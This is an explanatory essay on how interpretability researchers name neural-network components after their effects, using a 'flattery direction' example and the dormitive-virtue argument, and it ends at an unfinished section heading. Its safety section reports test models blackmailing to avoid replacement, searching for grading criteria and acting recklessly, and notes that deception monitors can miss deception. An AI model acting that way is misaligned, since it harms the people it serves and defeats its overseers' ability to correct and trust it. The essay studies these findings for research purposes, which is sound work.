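# Explaining neural network behaviour by internal states defined by their effects

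## Naming the internal states of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training process adjusts these numbers until the network performs well, but the developers usually cannot tell how the result works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

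In much of this work, researchers pick out a part of the network, name it, and then cite it to explain something the network did. Often the name comes from the behaviour the part is supposed to explain. This raises an old suspicion that the explanation is empty, like a doctor's claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

### The flattery case

Suppose researchers find a direction inside a chatbot, a kind of internal quantity that they can turn up and down. When they turn it up, the chatbot calls a mediocre poem one of the finest it has read, and it praises essays and holiday photographs in the same way. They name it "the flattery direction". A month later, without any intervention, the chatbot calls a user's weak business plan brilliant. The researchers inspect the records of that conversation and write, "The chatbot flattered the user because the flattery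 direction was active."

The sentence "the chatbot flattered the user because its flattery direction was active" can be read in two ways. It may mean that one measurable quantity in the network was high during the conversation, and that the reply would have been less flattering had it been low. On that reading, it adds a good deal to "the chatbot flattered the user". But "the flattery direction" may also be shorthand for whatever makes the chatbot flatter, and then the sentence means only that the chatbot flattered because of whatever makes it flatter.

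The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted named features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Willison, in a post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes their list of features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which includes one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. According to the United Nations University article *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, holding the sycophantic praise feature at five times its normal level made the model respond in an exaggerated manner.

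### Layers, activations and directions

A chatbot of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, computes new lists and passes them on. After the last layer, the network scores every possible next token. The word "brilliant" appears in the reply about the business plan because it scored well at that point.

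A layer's activations are the numbers it computes while the network processes a particular text. They differ between a business plan and a pancake recipe, whereas the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. A component is any part of the network that researchers can single out and change, such as a neuron, which contributes one number to a layer's activations, or an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

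A direction is also a component in this sense, though no single neuron corresponds to it. It is a vector with one fixed number for each activation in the layer, and its strength on a given input is how far the activations extend along it. For example, if a layer has only two activations, 3 and 1, then the strength of the length-one direction (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the sum works the same way. A common way to find a flattery direction is to subtract the average activations over sober replies from the average over flattering replies.

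A feature is a direction, or an entry in a dictionary of directions, that researchers take to stand for one concept or function. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes refers to something inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input. "The flattery feature" could mean a pattern in the model's activations or the flattering tone of a text. Here it always means the pattern in the activations.

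The dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small additional networks that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron active during flattery may also be active for French verbs, and researchers hope that one dictionary entry will respond to flattery alone. However, the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, running on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

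Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations in order to change behaviour. In the small example, adding twice the direction turns the activations (3, 1) into (4.6, 2.2) and raises the strength from 3 to 5. The researchers turned flattery up in this way. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) applies the same method to sycophancy. It takes a vector from layer 20 and adds it at that layer and the two neighbouring ones, with multipliers from −6 to 30. The negative multipliers are meant to suppress the behaviour. Multipliers that are too extreme can make the model's text incoherent, so the usable range has to be checked separately.

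In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and observe what changes. Removing the direction from the activations (3, 1) leaves (0.6, −0.8), whose strength along that direction is zero. In the flattery case, researchers can replay the conversation about the business plan with the direction removed and see whether the chatbot still calls the plan brilliant.

### Three ways of fixing a label

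Researchers can name a component after what activates it, its position and connections in the network, or its effect on the output. The choice matters because the property used to name a component no longer counts as a discovery about it, and its other properties still need testing.

Input-defined labels start from texts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting vector for "desperate" marks texts about desperation. They separately examined how the vector affects the model's own writing and found that it raised the scores of tokens such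 as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

If the researchers in the flattery case had worked this way, from stories about courtiers and fawning waiters, they would know that the direction is active when the text contains flattery. They would not know whether strengthening it makes the chatbot flatter anyone, or whether the praise for the business plan depended on it. Their description of what activates the direction could also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues report that people can find plausible descriptions for directions picked arbitrarily. They also describe a study in which annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which texts they saw.

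An internal state can also be labelled by its position and connections in the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", some heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it, so that the model can predict "B". These heads are named for their role in a circuit. A comparable label for the flattery direction would describe it as a direction that heads strengthen when they detect signs that the user wrote the text, and that later layers use to score words of praise. Researchers who had traced those connections would still have to test whether the result in real conversations is flattery or ordinary courtesy, and how much praise reaches the output by other routes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers would call an explanation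 mechanistic only if it covered the whole pathway from input to output, a standard that induction heads alone do not meet.

The flattery direction, as first described, has an output-defined label because researchers named it after the flattery that strengthening it produced. The label would still be output-defined if an automated procedure had chosen it on the same basis. The researchers therefore know what strengthening the direction does, at least on the prompts they tried. Open questions include what activates the direction in ordinary use, whether its ordinary levels are high enough to affect the chatbot's replies, and whether the chatbot would have praised the business plan without it.

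It is also unclear whether the direction governs one behaviour or several. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built separate vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, and each steered both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the matching vector moved sycophancy over a range of 22 per cent for facts and 59 per cent for opinions. When the vectors were swapped, those ranges shrank to 11 and 19 per cent. A single name for both vectors would therefore be tolerable in Gemma but a poor fit in Llama.

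Conversely, several directions may fit the same name. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers sycophancy with vectors for roles, none of which was extracted to target sycophancy. In a survey of related work, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that vectors for doubting and scrutinising personas achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, but were largely independent of it in direction. A vector that reduces sycophancy could equally be called "scepticism".

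Readers tend to fill such gaps without noticing. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) warns that citing an internal representation without saying what led to it may force the listener to assume the causes. For example, a listener who is told only that the flattery direction was active may suppose that the chatbot was trying to please, when an exclamation mark may have activated the direction. Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and what effects this has, and they treat every description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

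### Three kinds of circularity

People mean different things when they call an explanation circular, and an explanation may be circular in one sense but not in the others.

Definitional circularity occurs when a label is defined by the behaviour it is cited to explain. If "the flattery direction" means "the direction whose strengthening makes the chatbot flatter", then "strengthening the flattery direction makes the chatbot flatter" cannot be false, provided that such a direction exists. It may not exist. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports on a search for a direction behind a model's giving in under pushback, which found no usable one.

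Researchers can name an internal state after the behaviour it explains without making the evidence or the explanation circular. Suppose the researchers chose the direction on one set of prompts, confirmed its effect on a fresh set, and fixed in advance the strength that would count as active. They then measured the direction in the business plan conversation and found it far above that threshold. When they replayed the conversation with the direction ablated, the praise disappeared. Flattery is still part of what the name means, but the test used new data, and nobody could have deduced either result from the reply alone, because the chatbot might have flattered through some other mechanism while this direction stayed near zero.

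Evidential circularity occurs when researchers use some observations to choose a label and then count the same observations as a test of it. Suppose researchers steer a network with 5,000 candidate directions on 200 prompts, pick the one that raises flattery most, and label it only "direction 4,117". They then present its score on those 200 prompts as evidence that direction 4,117 drives flattery. The label doesn't define the direction by its effect on flattery, so the claim would be informative if true. But the best of 5,000 candidates was likely to score well on the prompts used to select it, partly through luck.

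Choosing a vector by its effect is ordinary practice and not a fault in itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares how well three sycophancy vectors and a random baseline steer a model into giving way to the user, and finds one of the vectors most effective. The reasoning would become circular only if someone later used that comparison as independent evidence that the vector was correctly named. *Playing Devil's Advocate* guards against a related problem by choosing its steering strength on a separate portion of the data.

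An explanation has explanatory circularity if it gives no information beyond the fact to be explained. Suppose a chatbot always writes the highest-scoring token, and its reply is explained this way: "It called the plan brilliant because the last layer gave 'brilliant' the highest score." Anyone who knows how this chatbot writes could have inferred that from the reply, and the same kind of explanation would apply equally to an insult or a recipe. This is true even though the scores help cause the reply, "the last layer" is not defined in terms of flattery, and no data has been used twice. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations in the field to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, among other conditions. The explanation based on scores names a cause, but it adds no information once the reply is known.

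### Labels in safety assessments

Developers have begun to use labels of this kind to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes tests in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic suggests that developers could track such vectors during training and deployment as an early warning of misbehaviour.

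Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a monitor of this sort built on SAE features for deception, reward hacking, distress and other concepts. The monitor flagged a training transcript when a feature's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for its grading criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. Reviewers had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses of a later model, Mythos 5, indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

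A wrong label can make such an assessment wrong in either direction. A "deception" feature that is also active when a model plays a villain will raise false alarms, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section headed "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model can deceive without activating the feature, a monitor that relies on the feature can miss the deception. Williams and colleagues raise the prior question of whether current models have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require.

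## How components are labelled from their effects on output

A few people named the flattery direction after amplifying it and reading what the chatbot wrote. An SAE may have tens of thousands of dictionary entries, too many to label this way, so researchers have developed largely automated procedures. Labelling a component with any of these procedures guarantees in advance that some later claim about it will be true.

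Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which starts with a component and looks for its role, from starting with a concept, such as flattery, and looking for a component that matches it. In the second approach, the researcher already has the label and has to find out whether anything in the network fits it.

### Vocabulary projection

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary and turns the final activations into a score, or logit, for each token. Each logit is calculated by the same multiplying and adding as a direction's strength. Vocabulary projection applies this matrix to a single feature's output vector, which is what the feature adds to the activations when it is active. The method requires no text. It ranks every token, and the top tokens supply the label.

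Suppose a layer has two activations and the feature's output vector is d = (1, 2). The vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (0.5, 1) for "bridge", (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 0.1) for "the". The projection gives these scores:

- bridge: 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5
- cat: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1
- the: 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

Most people would call this the bridge feature. Suppose a researcher steers the network by adding 2d to the activations. Layers in a language model mostly add to a running total, called the residual stream, so the added vector is still part of the total when the model scores the tokens. Along this direct path, the intervention raises the score of "bridge" by 2 × 2.5 = 5, lowers "cat" by 2 and raises "the" by 0.4, whatever the text is about. Anyone with the matrix could calculate these changes without running the network. The rise of 5 adds no evidence that the feature promotes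 "bridge", because it is just twice the 2.5 on which the label was based.

This arithmetic is not enough to predict the reply. If "cat" led "bridge" by 10 before the intervention, it still leads by 3 afterwards. Real models also rescale the final activations before scoring the tokens, so the actual rise depends on the other activations. Later layers may also react to the added vector. For example, one could write −2d into the residual stream, which would cancel the rise, or write something that favours "river".

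Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that removing an SAE feature changes the activations at its own layer along one fixed direction, scaled by how active the feature was. After that change passes through the later layers, its effect on the scores can differ from one text to the next, so it has to be measured.

The earlier a feature is in the network, the more layers can alter its effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in its projection. These descriptions predicted the effects of steering less well for features in early layers than for those near the end of the network.

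The direct path may also end at the wrong token position. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. They took the difference between the unembedding vectors for the names of two kinds of object and added it to the activations at the image positions. This moved the model's descriptions towards the intended object no more than random vectors did. One likely reason is that the direct path from an image position leads only to the score of the token right after that position. The words of the description come later, so an attention head would have to carry the added vector to them, and nothing in the unembedding matrix ensures that any head does.

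Projection takes only one matrix multiplication, but it can describe a feature only in words from the model's vocabulary, which may have no natural word for a feature that tracks a token's position in a sentence. It also does not show when the feature is active. For one feature in Gemma-2 2B, the top tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", which suggests the label "units of time". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, lists the inputs that activate the feature most, including "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". The feature apparently helps the model write phrases such as "election year", which would be hard to guess from the projection alone.

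### Automatic descriptions of amplified features

To include the later layers, researchers have to run the network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this in a second procedure, TokenChange. They pass 32 random snippets of text through the model and record the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Then they clamp the feature (hold it at a high value) and run the same snippets again. For each token, they average the change in score over all positions and snippets. They give GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest, and it writes a description of the feature.

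If researchers put the flattery direction through this procedure, the list might contain "brilliant", "stunning" and "masterpiece", and the description might be "words of high praise". They would have learned something they could not have computed from the direction and the unembedding matrix. Once they adopt the description as the label, it is not a new finding that clamping the feature at that level raises those words on snippets like these, but they still don't know what a smaller increase does.

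Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their descriptions with the usual kind, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature most. They used about 12,000 features and neurons from four models and gave every description two tests:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five.
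- In the output test, the model continued short openings such as "I think" while the researchers clamped the feature, and then did the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini read the description and had to pick the matching set of texts out of three.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and both kinds of output-based description did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15 to 30 per cent. Descriptions that combined all three sources beat each single method on both tests, except on the input test for the neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, where an input-based method that writes several descriptions and keeps the best came first.

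TokenChange had an advantage on the output test because the test repeats the intervention that produced its descriptions. Its success was therefore likely, although the different snippets and form of output meant it was not guaranteed. The success of vocabulary projection is more informative, because its descriptions came from the network's weights alone and could have failed if later layers had usually cancelled or redirected what the features wrote.

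The output test is also fairly easy, since a vague description can be enough to tell one feature from two random ones. Even so, the best scores were about 66 per cent for features in the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for those in the feed-forward blocks, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection activates them, so input-based methods cannot label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether output-based descriptions could help find inputs that activate these features. They built prompts for 1,850 dead features from each feature's description and token list. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in the feed-forward blocks. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token from the list, so these features respond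 to words that they promote or suppress. However, the experiment made about 1,600 attempts per feature and counted a single activation as success. Showing how much the labels contributed would require a comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

The strength of the intervention can also affect the label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) criticises the standard practice of naming a feature after the texts that activate it most and then checking the name by steering that feature alone, at one typical strength. It compares steering a single feature, a group of features together and random directions, at strengths that distort the activations by the same amount, and finds that each produces a different kind of output. A description based on clamping one feature at one level has the same weakness, because another level, or clamping another feature at the same time, might have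 suggested a different name.

Effects can also be used to filter labels that come from elsewhere. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took their labels from the tags that Stack Exchange users attach to posts. A feature that tends to be active in posts tagged "baseball" and inactive in the others becomes a candidate for that label. They then discarded candidates with a low output score, their proxy for how well a feature steers, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

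The filter makes a surviving feature more likely to steer the model towards something, but the match with the tag does not show that it steers towards baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen report that on AxBench, a steering benchmark, the selected features came close to a reference method based on fine-tuning but did not match asking the model to mention the topic. They also found that features chosen without the filter were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels". This second result is stronger evidence for the labels, because matching a feature with a tag does not guarantee that the feature affects what the model writes. They tuned some settings on steering results, but kept a second layer and four of the eleven forums out of the tuning.

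### Contrastive directions

To find a contrastive direction, researchers first choose a trait, such as flattery. They then subtract the average activations over sober replies from the average over flattering ones, and name the resulting direction after the trait.

For example, suppose the average activations are (4, 2) over flattering replies and (2, 1) over sober ones. The difference is v = (2, 1). The dot product of v with each average is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 for the flattering replies and 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 for the sober ones. The flattering replies score higher because the gap always equals the squared length of v, here 2² + 1² = 5, which is positive unless the two averages are identical. A researcher could therefore split any collection of replies at random, name the difference after one of the halves, and find that this half scores higher on average.

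Among the replies used in the subtraction, the flattery direction is guaranteed to have been stronger, on average, when the chatbot flattered. This may not be true of every reply in that set, and it may not be true of new replies. The subtraction also doesn't guarantee that steering with the direction will work, because nobody has yet changed the network and looked at the result.

Rajaram and colleagues built directions of this kind from images. For each of 50 random pairs of object types, they averaged LLaVA-Next's activations over the image positions for pictures of one type and subtracted the average for the other. When they added the "pizza" direction to the model's activations for a picture of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic. The description kept the outdoor setting, although the label "pizza" has nothing to do with the outdoors.

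Simple classifiers could identify what the image showed from activations throughout the model, but steering became weaker in later layers. After layer 12, the researchers could set all activations at the image positions to zero and the descriptions stayed almost as coherent. A direction taken from the image positions in a late layer may therefore separate pizzas from hay bales very well but have almost no effect on the model's answers.

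In the image experiment, the label clearly comes from the input, because the model did not make the pictures. The flattery case is harder, because researchers usually take their examples from the chatbot's own replies, which are both output and input. Sorting the replies by what the chatbot did suggests an output-defined label, but the chatbot also reads each token it writes before writing the next. Once it has written "What a magnificent", the activations at "magnificent" carry information about the praise so far, along with whatever the network is computing about the next word.

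Jørgensen and Hansen explain that information in such models flows only forwards along the text, so a model does not need to recompute earlier activations as it writes. The activations at "magnificent" would therefore be the same if somebody else had written the word after the same text. In the chatbot's own replies, flattering words before and after a given point nearly always occur together, since a reply that has gushed for one sentence usually goes on gushing, so averaging cannot separate the two. The direction may reflect either or both. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues have some of the same ambiguity, because Claude wrote the stories they came from.

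Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing examples in which either the text so far or the continuation contains flattery, but not both. When the chatbot has quoted a fawning letter and is about to criticise it, the flattery is in the text so far. At the last token of the user's message, just before a flattering reply, it is only in the continuation. Researchers also need to match the prompts. If the flattering replies are mostly about poems and the sober ones mostly about tax returns, the subtraction will also pick up the difference in topic.

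### Unsupervised steering vectors

It is possible to look for influential vectors without any concept in mind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the winter 2024 round of the MATS research programme, describes such a search. It adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations at a later layer change. In simplified form, the search adjusts θ to

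maximise Σ |h(θ) − h(0)|, with the length of θ fixed at R.

Here h(θ) is the later layer's activations when θ is present, h(0) is the same activations without it, and the sum runs over the tokens in one or more prompts. The vector's length, R, has to be fixed because a longer vector could nearly always cause a larger change. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Searches from different random starting points end at different vectors. The search can also be restricted to vectors at right angles to one another, so that they don't all produce the same behaviour.

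The search formula contains no behaviour, concept or example of a trait. Somebody labels the finished vector by adding it to the model's activations, reading what the model writes, and thinking of a name. The label is therefore based only on the vector's effects, whereas an SAE feature also has a record of texts that activate it, and a contrastive direction has the two groups of examples used to compute it.

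The best-known result is a vector found in Qwen-1.8B, a small model even by 2024 standards, by running the search on a single arithmetic prompt. The vector made the model work through the problem step by step, and the post calls it a chain-of-thought vector. On other problems of the same kind, it raised the model's accuracy from 11 to 63 per cent. A related search, which changes some of the network's weights instead of adding a vector, produced an adjustment that the post describes as "Portuguese math-reasoning".

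The "chain-of-thought vector" is so named because adding it to the original prompt makes the model reason step by step, so it has that effect by definition. Only experiments could show that it also improves performance on other problems. The vector could have produced a few lines of working on one prompt and nonsense on all others, and even a model that always showed its working could still have got the answers wrong.

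A large change in a later layer may not change the text in an interesting way. In another experiment, the author trained 32 vectors on one prompt that a larger model refused to answer. Most only made the model rephrase its refusal, and the post concentrates on four that did more. Vectors named this way have therefore also been selected for their effect on the text, a step that is not part of the formula.

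The post argues that a direction must be structurally important if it changes later activations a great deal, since random vectors of the same length change them very little. Such a large effect is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction, but it does not show that earlier layers ever produce it. The post acknowledges that some directions may be meaningful only on inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

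### Sorting features by the shape of their effects

All the labels so far summarise what a component does in general, which is reasonable if the component does roughly the same thing each time. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to check whether it does, and applied it to three types of SAE for the layer-12 activations of Gemma-2-2B.

For each text in which a feature is active, they rebuild the activations from the SAE's dictionary twice, once in full and once with the feature set to zero. They run both versions through the rest of the network and subtract one set of token scores from the other. Since both versions come from the SAE, its rebuilding errors don't distort the comparison. Each text yields one list of score changes, and the researchers scale every list to length one, so that only its direction matters. The main measure of consistency is the average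 agreement between pairs of texts,

C = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different texts i and k,

where vᵢ is the scaled list for text i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there are only two tokens and three texts, with the effects (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The pairs give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so C is about 0.79, and removing the feature does nearly the same thing each time. With the effects (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), C is −0.33.

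The method labels a feature with high agreement a "directed ray". If agreement is low, it checks for other patterns in a fixed order, such as effects that lie on one line but point both ways, effects that fall into a few clusters, and effects that spread over a small number of dimensions. The remaining features are diffuse or have no defined shape. Features with the same label do not necessarily promote similar words; two directed rays may share only the consistency of their effects.

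The researchers expected the shape to depend on what a feature is for, and collected two groups of features. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country that Paris is in. They found candidates by transferring parts of the activations from a sentence about one city into the same sentence about another. They then selected the features required for this transfer to change the country in the answer, say from France to Japan, without changing the city's other attributes.

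Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. The researchers chose features that were active in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and consistently active across different versions of the prompt. The tasks included copying, applying made-up rules and translating words.

The researchers chose the value-like features by intervening on the answer, so those features, taken together, affect the answer by construction. They required only that the pointer-like features be active, so the effect of those features was unknown until the researchers ablated them. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy on a task of attaching labels to words from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing randomly chosen features that were equally active left it at 94 per cent on average. Removing the pointer-like features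 lowered accuracy more than the random removals did in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, though some of the drops were small.

Consistent effects were rare among both pointer-like and value-like features. Of the 239 pointer-like selections, 159 had no defined shape, 74 were diffuse, and three were directed rays. Among the value-like features with enough data, between 14 and 36 per cent showed some low-dimensional pattern, depending on the type of SAE, but only 25 of 10,632 were directed rays. Hoang and colleagues suggest that pointer-like features rarely have consistent effects because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next has to favour different words each time.

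This is a difficulty for TokenChange, because it averages over texts. For a copying feature, the average might contain a little of "apple", "car" and everything else the model copied, and a language model asked to describe the list would probably miss the copying. The two methods intervene differently, since one removes a feature at its ordinary level and the other raises it well above that level. The findings also come from one layer of one small model, and most of the value-like features had either too little data or no defined shape. Still, a label that lists favoured words assumes that the feature favours the same words across texts, and few of these features did.

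Labelling a feature a "directed ray" means that its effects are similar across the sampled texts, so the label cannot also explain why they are similar. Hoang and colleagues call the labels descriptive rather than mechanistic, and each one is based on at most 64 texts.

In the table, the middle column lists the claims that no longer count as discoveries once a component has its label.

| Procedure | Fixed by construction | Left open |
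|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | The feature's vector raises the scores of the listed tokens along the direct path, ignoring normalisation | What later layers do with the vector; whether the model writes those tokens; what activates the feature |
| Automatic description of an amplified feature | On the sample texts, clamping the feature at the chosen level raises the average scores of the listed tokens | Effects at other strengths and in other texts; whether the written summary fits the list; whether ordinary levels of the feature matter |
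| Contrastive direction | The direction is stronger, on average, in the examples with the trait | Whether it separates new examples; whether it reflects the text so far or the text to come; whether changing it changes behaviour |
| Unsupervised steering vector | Adding the vector to the original prompt changes a later layer strongly and produces the behaviour in the name | Whether the behaviour appears on other prompts; whether the network ever produces the vector without intervention |
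| Sorting by the shape of effects | In the sampled texts, removing the feature changes the token scores in the pattern that the label describes | Whether the pattern holds in other texts; what the affected tokens have in common; which mechanism produces the pattern |

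## Why a cause defined by its effect seems to explain nothing

If researchers name a direction after the flattery it produces and then cite it to explain why the chatbot flattered somebody, they seem only to be renaming the behaviour. Philosophers' standard example of this kind of explanation comes from a seventeenth-century comedy.

### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, the hypochondriac Argan is persuaded to become a doctor. His brother tells him he needn't study first, because any nonsense sounds learned from a man in a doctor's gown and cap. In the mock ceremony that ends the play, an examiner asks Argan for the cause and reason why opium makes people sleep. He answers that opium contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a dormitive (sleep-inducing) virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus praises his answer and declares him worthy to join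 the profession.

Hutchison writes in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* that the lines refer to the late medieval scholastic doctrine of qualities, and that Molière's contemporaries had their own objections to scholastic metaphysics. Few people now defend that doctrine, but philosophers still use the joke against any explanation that names a cause after its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), saying that a drug has a dormitive virtue tells us "only a little, if anything" about why it puts people to sleep.

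### The analyticity argument

A dormitive virtue is an example of a disposition, a property that people define by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility and solubility are others. Some philosophers have argued that dispositions never cause or explain the behaviour that defines them. McKitrick calls one such argument the analyticity argument, because it relies on analytic truths, sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried". Applied to opium, it goes as follows:

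1. To have a dormitive virtue is just to have some property that tends to put people to sleep.
2. The link between a drug's dormitive virtue and the sleep of the people who take it is therefore conceptual. Anyone who understands the words can work it out without an experiment.
3. A conceptual link is not a causal or explanatory link.
4. Therefore the dormitive virtue neither causes nor explains the sleep.

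The same steps apply to the flattery direction:

1. To be the flattery direction is just to be a direction that tends to make the chatbot flatter when it is strong.
2. The link between a strong flattery direction and flattery is therefore conceptual.
3. A conceptual link is not a causal or explanatory link.
4. Therefore the strength of the flattery direction neither causes nor explains the flattery.

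The argument starts from a circular definition and concludes that the explanation is circular and that the direction is not a cause at all. It would be surprising if a definition alone could establish the second conclusion. If that conclusion were right, no experiment could show that a component defined by its output caused the behaviour it is named after, even if the behaviour disappeared every time researchers ablated the component.

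In *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, Handfield rejects premise 2. He denies that the connection between a disposition and the resulting behaviour is conceptual, because the connection seems to be a natural process that one can imagine failing without contradiction. His pot plant, for example, is disposed to dry out if left in the sun, but he prevents this by watering it. Philosophers call this kind of interference a mask. Similarly, the chatbot's flattery direction might be strong while its reply stays sober, if the developer's standing instructions require it to be blunt.

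A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that, by definition, the chatbot flatters when the direction is strong enough and nothing interferes. We need no experiment to establish that. But suppose the researchers named the direction after raising its strength to 7, and its strength in the conversation about the business plan was 5. We can't tell from the definition alone whether 5 was strong enough or whether anything interfered.

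### One event, two descriptions

Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) answered a similar argument about human action. Philosophers such as Melden had held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, so a person's reason for an action, such as wanting to turn on the light, was too closely tied to the action to be its cause.

Davidson's reply begins with any true statement of the form "A caused B". Since A is the cause of B, we can replace "A" with "the cause of B", which gives "the cause of B caused B". The new sentence is analytic, but A still caused B. Describing the events differently can make a causal statement analytic, but its truth depends on which events it describes.

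Suppose that just before the chatbot wrote "brilliant", the strength of one direction rose from 1 to 5 and caused the praise. One researcher writes, "The rise in direction 4,117 caused the praise." Another writes, "The activation of the flattery direction caused the praise." Both are describing the same rise, so if the first researcher is right, the second is too. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about causation, because one event can cause another even when someone describes the cause in terms of its effect.

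This reply removes an objection, but to show that the rise caused the praise, the researchers still need evidence from the conversation itself, such as a replay with the direction ablated. How much such a replay can establish is a further problem.

The reply also does little for explanation, which depends heavily on how the speaker describes the cause. It is true that the praise was caused by its cause, but someone who hears this learns nothing. Davidson accepts a milder version of this point. He says that solubility explains dissolving in a "relatively trivial way", and that citing a crystalline structure whose connection with dissolving we knew only from experiments would be far more interesting.

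He thinks desires explain actions better than solubility explains dissolving. He treats solubility as defined by a single test, whereas a desire also shows in feelings and in actions it is not the reason for. When the researchers named the flattery direction, it too had been tested in only one way, since they had only turned it up and read the replies.

One might object that Davidson's reply is about events, while the analyticity argument is about properties. Swallowing the pill caused the sleep however we describe the swallowing, but that leaves open whether it did so because the pill was dormitive. McKitrick (2005), in *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, compares several accounts of what makes a property causally relevant to an effect and concludes that the most plausible ones count dispositions as relevant. One idea she considers is counterfactual dependence, meaning that the effect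 would not have occurred without the property. If the pill had not been dormitive, the patient would have stayed awake.

Some philosophers reply with the exclusion argument, which holds that the pill's chemistry alone causes the sleep. That dispute is about which property causes the sleep, and it would remain even if nobody had named the pill's property after sleep.

### Using the effect to find the component

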